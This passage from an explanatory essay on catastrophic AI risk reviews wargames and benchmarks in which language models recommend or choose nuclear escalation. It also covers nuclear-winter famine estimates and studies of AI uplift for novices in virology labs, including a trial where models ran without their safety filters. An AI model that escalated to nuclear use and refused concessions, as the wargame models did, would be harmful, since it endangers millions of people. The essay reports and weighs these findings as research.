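| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Threats tended to fail, and opponents reduced their level of violence only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action.

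Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every match against the other models, and it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. He accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. The result is still worrying because real nuclear decisions may have to be made in minutes.

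The game's rules help explain the escalation. Each turn, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate and little reason to make concessions. Territory was only a score, and it did not account for the millions of people a nuclear strike would kill.

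The instructions may have pushed the models toward aggression too. They described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios told a player that its opportunity might not come again. Payne answers that every model played both sides, and that their behaviour differed widely under the same instructions. This is a good reply to the charge that the script dictated the models' behaviour, but it doesn't address the scoring, which rewarded aggression on both sides in every game.

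### The accidents

The simulation also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The model was told that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the more aggressive action. Payne wanted to represent miscommunication, technical failure and unauthorised action, and to see whether the models could cope.

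These chances add up over a game. If each nuclear-level action has a 10% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in ten such actions is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Accidents happened in 86% of the games and caused two of the three cases of strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, but the program changed both choices to strategic nuclear war. In the third case, Gemini chose it deliberately.

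Critics writing online objected that accidents in the simulation could only make things worse. Real failures sometimes prevent escalation. The simulation had no equivalent of a weapon that failed to launch, or of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who received a computer warning of an American attack in 1983, judged it to be false and did not report it to his superiors.

The critics also complained that the published totals mix accidents with choices, and that news coverage left readers thinking the models couldn't stop recommending nuclear strikes. They have a point. Payne makes clear in the main text that GPT-5.2 did not choose strategic nuclear war, but in some footnotes he says it did. A reader who looked only at the table would conclude that GPT-5.2 was the model most willing to start one. Without the accidents, its figure would be zero, and the total for all three models would be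 one in 42 appearances.

This criticism does much less to explain why models crossed the lower nuclear thresholds. The critics counted 46 accidents among the 658 moves, so the models chose about 93% of the moves themselves. Some accidents may have pushed a model into tactical nuclear use that it had not chosen. But the models often defended limited nuclear use in their written reasoning, and the expanded campaign that GPT-5.2 did choose was already a nuclear attack. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models would choose all-out war, and better evidence that they will use smaller nuclear weapons in a game that rewards doing so.

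### A larger test with calmer results

A study published in August 2026 leaves a very different impression. Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. By changing the country that the model was advising and adding sentences to some scenarios, they produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times:

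9,514 × 8 × 5 = 380,560 answers

About half of the scenarios concerned a crisis or conflict that might escalate. In these, the model had to recommend one of five responses: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or the use of nuclear weapons. The other scenarios were about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of the nuclear choices were threats. The rate of recommending nuclear use was below 2% for every model and zero for Claude.

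The results also depended on the country. On average, models recommended nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% of the time when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some openly threaten early use. For three models, the rate also rose by four to eight percentage points when the scenario described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as an option.

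The models often gave different answers even when the wording of the prompt was identical. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with agreement ranging from 25% for the Chinese model DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, a model gave a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could therefore get very different advice without knowing it.

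Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, however. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers. At the same time, it chose no escalation more often than any other model. An average can hide a few extreme recommendations, which matter most in a nuclear crisis.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Differences between the models tested can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-5.2 appears in both studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games, though accidents may have caused some of these uses. On Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. Much of the gap comes from how the studies count. Payne's headline figures count a game if a model crossed a threshold even once, while the benchmark counts each answer separately.

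Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gives 32 choices between the two sides. Suppose that each choice had a 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, the highest rate in the benchmark, and that the choices were independent. The chance of at least one nuclear use in a game would be:

1 − 0.981³² ≈ 46%

Such a small rate per answer would thus lead to nuclear use in nearly half of all games, still well short of the 95% that Payne found. His scoring rule, the accidents and the pressure of a hostile opponent probably explain much of the remaining gap. In the benchmark, nobody answers a threat with a bigger one, and a model gains nothing by being aggressive.

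Payne's games unfold over many decisions, as a real crisis does, so they capture a danger that single questions miss. The benchmark has far more data and repeats each question, so researchers can tell a stable tendency from chance. Payne says that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions about all of his findings. The benchmark's multiple-choice format excludes actions such as private negotiation or asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time.

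Neither study compares models with people facing the same choices. Jensen and colleagues mention an earlier simulated conflict between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but that simulation had no nuclear options. Without a human comparison, it is hard to say whether a nuclear threat in 8% or 23% of answers is reckless or roughly what human advisers would suggest.

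The studies also differ greatly from real command. Payne writes that "no one proposes" letting language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues don't support it either. An armed force would probably give a model particular instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change its behaviour. Its advice would also go to officers, who might reject it or trust it too much. To measure the advice's effect, researchers would need to give some officers a model's recommendation in a simulated crisis, give others none, and compare their decisions.

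## Whether nuclear war and failed harvests could kill billions

Published estimates put the direct deaths from even a very large nuclear war in the hundreds of millions. Such a war, if AI helped to start it, would kill more than half of humanity only if a famine followed. The size of the famine would depend largely on how much smoke from burning cities reached the upper atmosphere, which scientists have debated since the 1980s.

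### How burning cities could cause a famine

The heat of a nuclear explosion over a city ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more fires by wrecking buildings. If enough of these fires merge, they form a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and sends up a single tall column of smoke. The smoke contains soot, also called black carbon, which absorbs sunlight.

How long the smoke stays in the air depends on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain removes most smoke particles within about a week. The stratosphere, which begins 7 to 20 kilometres up depending on latitude, is too dry for rain, so soot can stay there for years and spread around the world. Sunlight also heats the soot, which makes it rise further. This account follows the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a scientific review that the US Congress ordered.

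Soot at that height would dim sunlight, and land would cool quickly. Crops ripen more slowly in the cold, and many would die or fail to ripen. Rainfall would also decline, especially in regions that depend on a summer monsoon.

Because the soot spreads, harvests would fail in countries that nobody had attacked. Countries that import much of their food could also lose their suppliers, since exporters would probably keep their food for their own people. Most of the projected deaths are therefore outside the countries at war.

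### The estimate of more than five billion deaths

Later studies of the famine, such as *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025), use crop figures that Xia and colleagues published in *Nature Food* in 2022. Xia and colleagues started with six amounts of soot and matched each to an illustrative war lasting one week. They used a climate model to estimate the changes in temperature, sunlight and rain, then fed these into a model of four major crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat) and a model of ocean fisheries. From the results, they estimated how much food each country would have in the second year after the war.

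| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Warheads used on cities | People killed directly | People without food after two years | Share of 2010 population without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.43 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.08 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.51 billion | 37% |
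| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.34 billion | 80% |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. Xia and colleagues describe the last row as a war between the United States and Russia, but it also includes attacks on China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

In the largest war, average temperatures over farmland fall by as much as 14.8°C. For comparison, the whole world was about 5°C cooler than now during the last ice age. Calories from the four crops fall by around 90% within three to four years. Even the smallest war cuts them by 7%, a larger drop than any since records began in 1961. Fishing could not fill the gap, because wild ocean fish provide only about 0.5% of the calories people eat.

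The figures for people without food are based on assumptions about what people would do. International food trade stops completely, and people eat all the stored food in the first year. Half of the grain that now feeds livestock goes to people, and the rest still goes to animals. Each country then gives enough food to as many people as it can support and none to everyone else.

A simplified calculation for the largest war shows how a fall in food supply becomes a number of people. In 2010 the world's food supply came to 2,855 kilocalories per person per day. Households wasted about a fifth of it, which left roughly 2,284. The war cuts this by 77.1%:

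2,284 × (1 − 0.771) ≈ 523 kilocalories per person per day

Xia and colleagues assume that a person needs 1,911 kilocalories a day to survive and keep working while underweight. The share of people the food could support is therefore:

523 ÷ 1,911 ≈ 27%

The study covers countries with a combined population of 6.7 billion in 2010, so about 1.8 billion people would have enough food and 4.9 billion would have none. The published figure is higher, at 5.34 billion, because without trade, countries with spare food cannot send it to countries that need it. That figure is about 80% of the population studied, and 80% of today's 8.2 billion people would be about 6.5 billion.

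This method counts everyone the food could not support as dead. It also assumes an extremely harsh distribution, but sharing so little food equally would be even worse, because nobody can live for long on 523 kilocalories a day. Sharing would save lives after a smaller war. In the 47-million-tonne scenario, Xia and colleagues find that the world could grow enough for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing and shared the food equally across countries. The 2.5 billion deaths in that scenario would occur because food did not reach people.

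In the largest scenario, most of the people without food would live outside the seven countries under attack. Those countries had about 2.1 billion people in 2010. Even if all of them starved, at least 3.2 billion of the 5.34 billion people without food would live elsewhere.

Some of Xia and colleagues' assumptions make the estimated toll too high. They count people who died in the explosions as still needing food, and they don't allow farmers to switch crops or build greenhouses. Other assumptions make it too low, since the models leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and ultraviolet damage to crops. The study uses one climate model and one crop model, with a single simulation for each of the five larger wars. However, other climate models have given very similar results for the smallest and largest amounts of soot.

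Of the six wars, only the largest leaves more than half of humanity without food. If the number of people without food rose in a straight line between the last two rows of the table, it would reach half of humanity at about 78 million tonnes of soot. The real threshold is probably somewhat lower, because each extra tonne does less harm as the total rises. So if the largest war sent up less than about half as much soot as Xia and colleagues assume, the famine would probably kill billions of people, but less than half of humanity.

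### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

The main challenge to these figures comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018) simulated the fires from the smallest of these wars, with 100 warheads, instead of assuming an amount of soot. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the 5 million usually assumed, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it.

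When Reisner and colleagues instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, their climate model gave about the same cooling as earlier studies, so the two sides largely agree about what high-altitude soot would do. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the two sides and traces their disagreement to the soot put into the climate models and the kind of fire that would follow an explosion.

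Alan Robock, a co-author of the famine study, and other critics objected that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind. They also said the simulation was too short and left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses into clouds, which can push smoke several kilometres higher. In their 2019 *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.*, Reisner and colleagues reported more simulations with different amounts of fuel, said their winds were too light to prevent a firestorm, and argued that most of the soot that can reach high altitudes does so early. They agreed that the effect of clouds needed more research.

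In their reply, Reisner and colleagues also conceded that the simulated fire never became a firestorm, but argued that this was realistic because concrete buildings dominate the dense city centres of India and Pakistan. If they are right, the result may not apply to cities with more to burn. They also studied a war with 100 fairly small warheads, so their result can't establish what 4,400 larger ones would do.

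Wagman and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, found that the climate effect depends heavily on how much fuel burns. When their simulated fires burned 10 kilograms of material per square metre, the weather quickly removed the soot and the global climate did not change. With 160 kilograms per square metre and 100 simultaneous fires like the urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies. Both sides of the debate can cite these results, which suggest that surveying the burnable material in modern cities might do more to settle it than another climate model.

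There is little historical evidence about urban fires on this scale. The firestorm after the 1943 bombing of Hamburg sent smoke to an estimated height of 9 to 12 kilometres, near the bottom of the stratosphere. The atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki burned about a quarter of the area burned in Hiroshima, possibly because Nagasaki had less fuel and hills shielded part of the city.

Wildfires provide better measurements. During the Australian fires of 2019–20, satellites tracked smoke as it warmed in the sun and rose from 14 to 30 kilometres in about two months. The National Academies estimate that about a quarter of the smoke particles from those fires reached the stratosphere, with an uncertainty almost as large as the estimate. These findings support the idea that smoke can lift itself, but the smoke was only about 2.5% black carbon. Some simulations of nuclear war assume pure black carbon,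 which would rise faster and stay up longer. They also involve far more soot. According to Xia and colleagues, recent large forest fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes into the stratosphere, and 150 million tonnes is 7,500 times as much.

The National Academies committee did not take a side, run its own models or link any particular war to a particular outcome. It concluded that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about how a war would unfold, how cities would burn and how societies would react (National Academies). Uncertainty at each step adds to the uncertainty of the final result. The committee recommended that US agencies organise systematic comparisons between models, like those climate scientists already make for global warming.

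The committee's choice of wars gives some support to people who think the five-billion figure is too high. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, because it assumes that countries would use about half of their arsenals and keep the rest in reserve (National Academies). If each warhead produced as much soot as in Xia and colleagues' largest war, the total would be:

150 million × 2,000 ÷ 4,400 ≈ 68 million tonnes

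By the rough calculation above, that would leave close to half of humanity without food. The committee also wants future studies to include a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets, which would probably lower their estimates of soot per warhead. At the report's launch, committee members said researchers should focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

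Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross, a historian, thinks the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because a nuclear winter would make a first strike suicidal even if the enemy never fired back. He criticises the laboratories for not working with their civilian colleagues, but accepts that criticism of the civilian research is often fair. The laboratories' interest is a good reason to want independent checks, but it isn't evidence of how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

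Until there is better evidence, the five-billion estimate seems best read as what could happen after a very large war aimed at cities, if firestorms formed and the soot rose, and not as a forecast for nuclear war in general. But the Los Alamos results do not show that a large war would leave the world's harvests unharmed.

### Rationing, trade and emergency foods

Other critics accept the soot estimate but question the predicted famine. In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) asked how many people the world could feed in the 150-million-tonne scenario if it tried. Most of them work at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. Their model calculates the best use of the available food each month for ten years.

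They added measures one at a time. Each percentage below is the share of people who could receive 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month if everyone else received nothing.

| Measures taken (each row adds to the one above) | Food trade stops | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | no figure |
| Less waste, and less food used for animals and biofuel | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing of stored food for the coldest years | 37% | no figure |
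| Animals and biofuel get crops only after people have enough | 51% | 69% |
| Emergency foods | 68% | 109% |

The first row is close to what Xia and colleagues found, and would leave about 7 billion people unfed at today's population. By the fourth row, the number unfed falls to about 4 billion, just under half of humanity, even without trade or new kinds of food. With continued trade and emergency foods, the world could feed everyone.

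The emergency foods include seaweed, cold-tolerant crops, and sugar that converted paper mills would make from wood and other plant fibre. Factories would also produce protein from microbes that feed on natural gas. The plan for low-cost greenhouses covers 190 million hectares, almost the size of Mexico. Rivers and colleagues assume that governments would spend $30 million to $300 million on preparation. Even the higher figure is less than four cents for each person alive, although building everything after the war would cost far more.

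New factories and greenhouses take time to build, and until they are ready people have to live on stored food. Without rationing, the emergency foods help 11% of the population instead of 17%. But rationing has to begin while warehouses are still well stocked, so a government would have to take grain from farmers and force people to eat less before most of them had seen a harvest fail.

Rivers and colleagues say their percentages are probably upper limits on how many people would survive the famine. The model leaves out deaths from the explosions, continued fighting, food riots, hoarding and economic collapse. It also assumes that farmers can still get seeds and fertiliser, which seems doubtful after a war that had destroyed much of the industry of seven major economies. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* notes that industrial production would plummet in the countries hit,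 and that the resulting shortages of fertiliser and pesticides would reduce harvests further.

The other large uncertainty is whether countries would keep trading food, which determines whether 68% of people or all of them could be fed. Governments have restricted food exports in much smaller crises, and Rivers and colleagues think most food trade could stop unless countries had agreed in advance to continue it. But they also argue that countries able to produce emergency foods would have less reason to restrict exports.

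Exports could collapse even without bans. Jehn and colleagues modelled trade in the four major crops after a war producing 37 million tonnes of soot, and found that most countries would lose 50% to 100% of their imports. They assumed that each country's exports would fall by the same percentage as its harvest, but real governments would probably cut exports by more. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of grain, eats 70 and exports 30. After a 30% loss, it has 70 tonnes, just enough for its own people. In the model, it would still export 21 tonnes, but its government might well export nothing.

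These studies come from a fairly small circle of researchers. Two of the people who wrote the ALLFED paper also worked on the trade study, as did Xia. The studies make a good case that the death toll after a given war could vary by billions depending on how governments responded. They are a much weaker guide to how governments would respond, and survivors might have little trust in the countries they had just been fighting.

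Extinction would remain unlikely even if cooperation failed. Xia and colleagues find that Australia could still feed its people in the largest scenario, because its wheat harvest would hold up. New Zealand would also do better than most countries, although both countries would probably receive many refugees.

### Crop failure without a nuclear war

Harvests could also fail for other reasons, but published estimates of the losses are smaller. The article *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures*, from ALLFED, estimates that up to 40% of staple crops could be lost if farmers could not trade or obtain fertiliser, fuel and machinery. A worldwide power cut, perhaps after a severe solar storm, could have this effect by stopping the factories that make farm supplies. A human epidemic could do the same if too many people were unable or unwilling to work.

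The earlier calculation gives a rough idea of what such a loss would mean. If the food available to people fell by 40%, from 2,284 to 1,370 kilocalories a day, the world could support about 72% of its population:

1,370 ÷ 1,911 ≈ 72%

The other 28% would be about 2.3 billion people today. Food supply would have to fall by about 58% for half of humanity to go unfed. The real toll from a 40% loss of crops could be lower, since people could eat some of the grain that now feeds animals. It could also be higher, since a society without electricity would have trouble moving and storing food, and people would die for other reasons too.

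Trade would probably fall less after a loss of infrastructure than after a nuclear war. Jehn and colleagues compared a loss of infrastructure with a war that did similar damage to wheat, and found that most countries would lose 25% to 50% of their imports in the first case and 50% to 100% in the second. The losses would be more evenly spread without infrastructure, while nuclear cooling would hit the main exporters especially hard.

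The variety of crops people grow limits the damage a crop disease can do, because most diseases attack one kind of plant or a few close relatives. If a disease completely destroyed a crop that supplied a fifth of the world's food, the average supply would fall to about 1,827 kilocalories per person a day, enough for 96% of people if it reached them. Places that depended on that crop would suffer terrible hunger. But stored food would give farmers a season or more to plant something else, and imports could cover part of the gap in the meantime. In the food crisis of 2008, a quarter of the 77 countries surveyed by the United Nations' food agency took action to increase their food supply.

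Smaller shocks are much more likely. Jehn and colleagues cite an estimated 80% chance that bad harvests in several major farming regions at once will cut global yields by at least 10% at some point this century, though they call such numbers highly uncertain. On the figures used here, the world's food supply could fall by about 16% before there was too little for everyone. People would go hungry long before that, because food doesn't reach everyone even in good years. In 2020, between 720 million and 811 million people were undernourished, although the world produced more than enough food for everyone.

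### What AI changes

AI could make a nuclear war more likely or larger, but once the warheads have exploded, the severity of the famine depends on how much smoke the fires produce, how crops respond and what the surviving governments do. An AI system no more capable than a skilled person could therefore contribute to billions of deaths, because the destruction would come from the weapons and most of the deaths from famine caused by the cold.

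That also limits how much of the danger is due to AI. Rivers and colleagues cite estimates that put the chance of nuclear war at about 1% a year. Over 20 years, that adds up to about 18%. Suppose AI raised the yearly chance to 1.2%:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18.2%

1 − 0.988²⁰ ≈ 21.5%

AI would then add about 3.3 percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war. Most of those wars might be too small, or produce too little high-altitude soot, to starve half of humanity. If one in ten were bad enough, AI would add about 0.33 percentage points, or 1 in 300, to the chance that most people die this way. The 1.2% and the one in ten are invented, and AI that improved early warning could lower the risk instead. But preparations to ration food and keep trade going would save as many lives if a machine's mistake started the war as if a person's did.

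## What laboratory access adds to an AI's knowledge

Nuclear weapons already exist, so an AI could contribute to billions of deaths without making a weapon. To kill that many people with a disease, somebody would first have to do a lot of laboratory work. Amodei fears that AI will give the necessary skill to people who already want to kill. Whether that fear is justified depends on how far a chatbot's advice, or equipment under an AI's control, can replace years of practice.

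### Knowing and doing

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. A baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, but it is hard to describe that feel fully in a recipe. Laboratory work involves many judgements of this kind, so two people who follow the same written instructions may get different results.

*Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, a sceptical response in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists to the alarm about chatbots in 2023, builds on this by arguing that skill is a greater barrier to biological weapons than materials are. Living organisms change and behave unpredictably, so making weapons from them takes a long period of trial and error. If the work were simple, the article argues, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded. Attacks by groups outside government have been basic, and no deliberate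 use of disease has had a major effect on a war.

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the chemical attack in Tokyo, is the usual example. It had money, laboratories and scientifically trained members, and spent years trying to use biological weapons, but is not known to have killed anyone with them. Some governments got much further. The Soviet Union produced biological weapons in quantity, but employed tens of thousands of people over several decades to do so.

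This history is good evidence that written knowledge and money are not enough. It is weaker evidence that tacit knowledge was the main obstacle, because secret programmes also suffer from bad management, fear of discovery and isolation from other scientists. AI might help most with the isolation, since a group could ask it questions that they wouldn't risk asking an expert.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the barrier is lower than it looks. They work with SecureBio, which studies biological risks. They think people use “tacit knowledge” to describe very different skills. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to work out why an experiment has failed in a way nobody has documented takes years.

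Jia and colleagues point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year, some still at school, enter an international competition to engineer biological systems. Basic competence is therefore common. They conclude that would-be attackers' inexperience is a poor safeguard, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills.

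That may be true of attacks that would harm some people, but it is less convincing for a catastrophe that killed billions. The RAND team's worst case was a deliberately designed disease, and designing one would require the expert judgement that Jia and colleagues agree takes years to acquire.

AI could supply missing laboratory skill in two ways. It could coach a person, who would describe a problem or upload a photograph and get advice. Or it could control automated equipment, which needs no human dexterity for the steps it performs. Coaching is easier to arrange, and researchers have studied it more.

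### Tests of what models know

AI models already beat experts on written questions about laboratory work. The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, which virologists wrote and reviewed. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of the virology experts who took it, even though each expert answered questions in their own specialty (METR, 2026).

The test covers practical knowledge, including how to troubleshoot an experiment, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it measures knowledge relevant to risk rather than the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The full version has 279 questions, but 172 require images, so a developer that uses only the text questions tests a model on 107.

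The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern in its tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models released up to October 2025 with people who have doctorates or equivalent experience. The experts scored 38% on more than 280 open-ended biology questions, and the best models exceeded that score by up to 60%. On questions about fixing failed biology experiments, the experts scored 44% and the most advanced models did almost 90% better.

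A model with scores like these can answer good questions well, but the person in the laboratory also has to notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately and recognise a bad answer. A beginner may be unable to do any of this, so researchers have also tested people who use the models.

AISI asked non-experts to write plans for a difficult virology procedure. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are not the same as chances. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, a figure invented for illustration, their odds would have been 1 to 4, or 0.25. The AI group's chance of success would then have been:

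0.25 × 4.7 = 1.175

1.175 ÷ (1 + 1.175) ≈ 54%

That would be a large improvement, though less than 4.7 times the original 20%.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also compares beginners using AI with beginners using only the internet. Ten people without a science background spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer computer tasks, typically one each. Participants with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without it. The models often did better alone than with a beginner, which suggests that beginners don't make full use of the models' abilities.

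These results are strong evidence that AI helps novices on paper. Nobody in either study had to make anything work.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Early research on this kind of help, which specialists call uplift, was less informative. In a widely reported 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic and quickly got alarming answers. No comparison group used a search engine instead, so the exercise could not show what the chatbots added. RAND and OpenAI published studies with comparison groups in 2024 and found no statistically significant advantage from AI. But these studies assessed written plans, and the models they used are now far out of date.

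In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with biology tasks in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or were much shorter.

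In the summer of 2025 the participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 sessions of four hours. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. Their five tasks represented the skills needed to produce a virus, and the main measure was how many people completed the three central ones. The graders did not know who had used AI.

| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only |
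|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| What surveyed forecasters had expected | 27% | 12% |
| What the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completed the easiest central task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same task, among people with near-complete attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no significant difference on the main measure. Sceptics usually quote this result, and it counts against the idea that a chatbot in 2025 could turn almost anyone into a competent virologist. The models beat experts on written tests, yet 73 of the 77 people who had access to them did not finish.

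The result is much less informative about smaller effects, because only nine people finished in total. If two more members of the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The trial would therefore probably have found no significant effect even if AI was quite useful.

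After the trial had ended, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. AI users also got further through the work, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These later analyses deserve less weight than the main measure, which the team had registered in advance, but they all suggest a modest benefit.

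Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, those who had AI became less confident that it was helping, while those who didn't have it became more confident that it would have helped.

Specialists predicted the outcome badly. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. On average, they expected AI to more than double the completion rate. Sceptics' intuitions were also wrong. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find one task hard because it relies on tacit skill, but more than half of the internet group completed it without a teacher. Expert opinion about which parts of laboratory work are difficult therefore seems unreliable for estimating the danger.

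Even a strongly positive result would not have shown that a beginner with AI could make a weapon. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But someone determined to cause harm might persist for much longer than the study's eight weeks.

### Was it the hands or the advice?

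The completion rate may have been low because beginners lacked hands-on practice, in which case better chatbots would help only a little. Another possible explanation is that the chatbots gave bad advice, a problem that could disappear with the next generation of models.

SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reported that the models had often given wrong advice, including on work that needed only a computer. For one task, the original analysis had suggested that 56 of the AI users began the hands-on part properly prepared. The new analysis put the number at 29. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate of those who had a real chance was about twice as high as it had seemed:

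12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21%

12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41%

If all 56 had been properly prepared and had then succeeded at the higher rate, about 23 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the participants who prepared correctly may also have been better at the practical work. It still suggests that bad advice caused much of the failure.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial might show a larger effect. Better answers don't prove that it would, because the 2025 models also looked excellent on written tests before the trial, and most of the 29 people who were properly prepared still failed.

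Some less detailed evidence counts against the argument from tacit knowledge. AISI says that in its internal studies, novices have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, and those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the one task where they tested for it. The link AISI reports could also arise because keener novices both ask more questions and work harder.

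The laboratory trials so far have tested beginners, who may not be the people AI helps most. Hong and colleagues suggest that someone with training can ask AI better questions and spot its wrong answers. If so, AI's first large effect would be to make moderately skilled people more capable, and a trial of novices would not detect it. These people are far fewer than novices, but they start much closer to being dangerous.

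### Laboratories that AI can run

If an AI can only coach, a person still has to do the laboratory work. Direct laboratory access could let the AI rely less on that person's skill, and possibly work without them fully understanding what the work was for.

In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 model had made a routine and harmless laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), scientists did all the physical work, testing the changes GPT-5 suggested and reporting the results so that it could suggest more. The improvement is impressive, but it came from trained staff working on a well-understood procedure in which success was easy to measure.

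By November 2026, machines were doing more of the laboratory handling. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents turn a plain-language request into a plan and coordinate the instruments that carry it out. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and read it back.

Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared materials, replaced supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals. Turner notes that the research does not establish that a novice could use such a system for dangerous work, or measure how much help it would give. But he also points out that the person who requests an experiment no longer has to supply the expertise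 that supports it.

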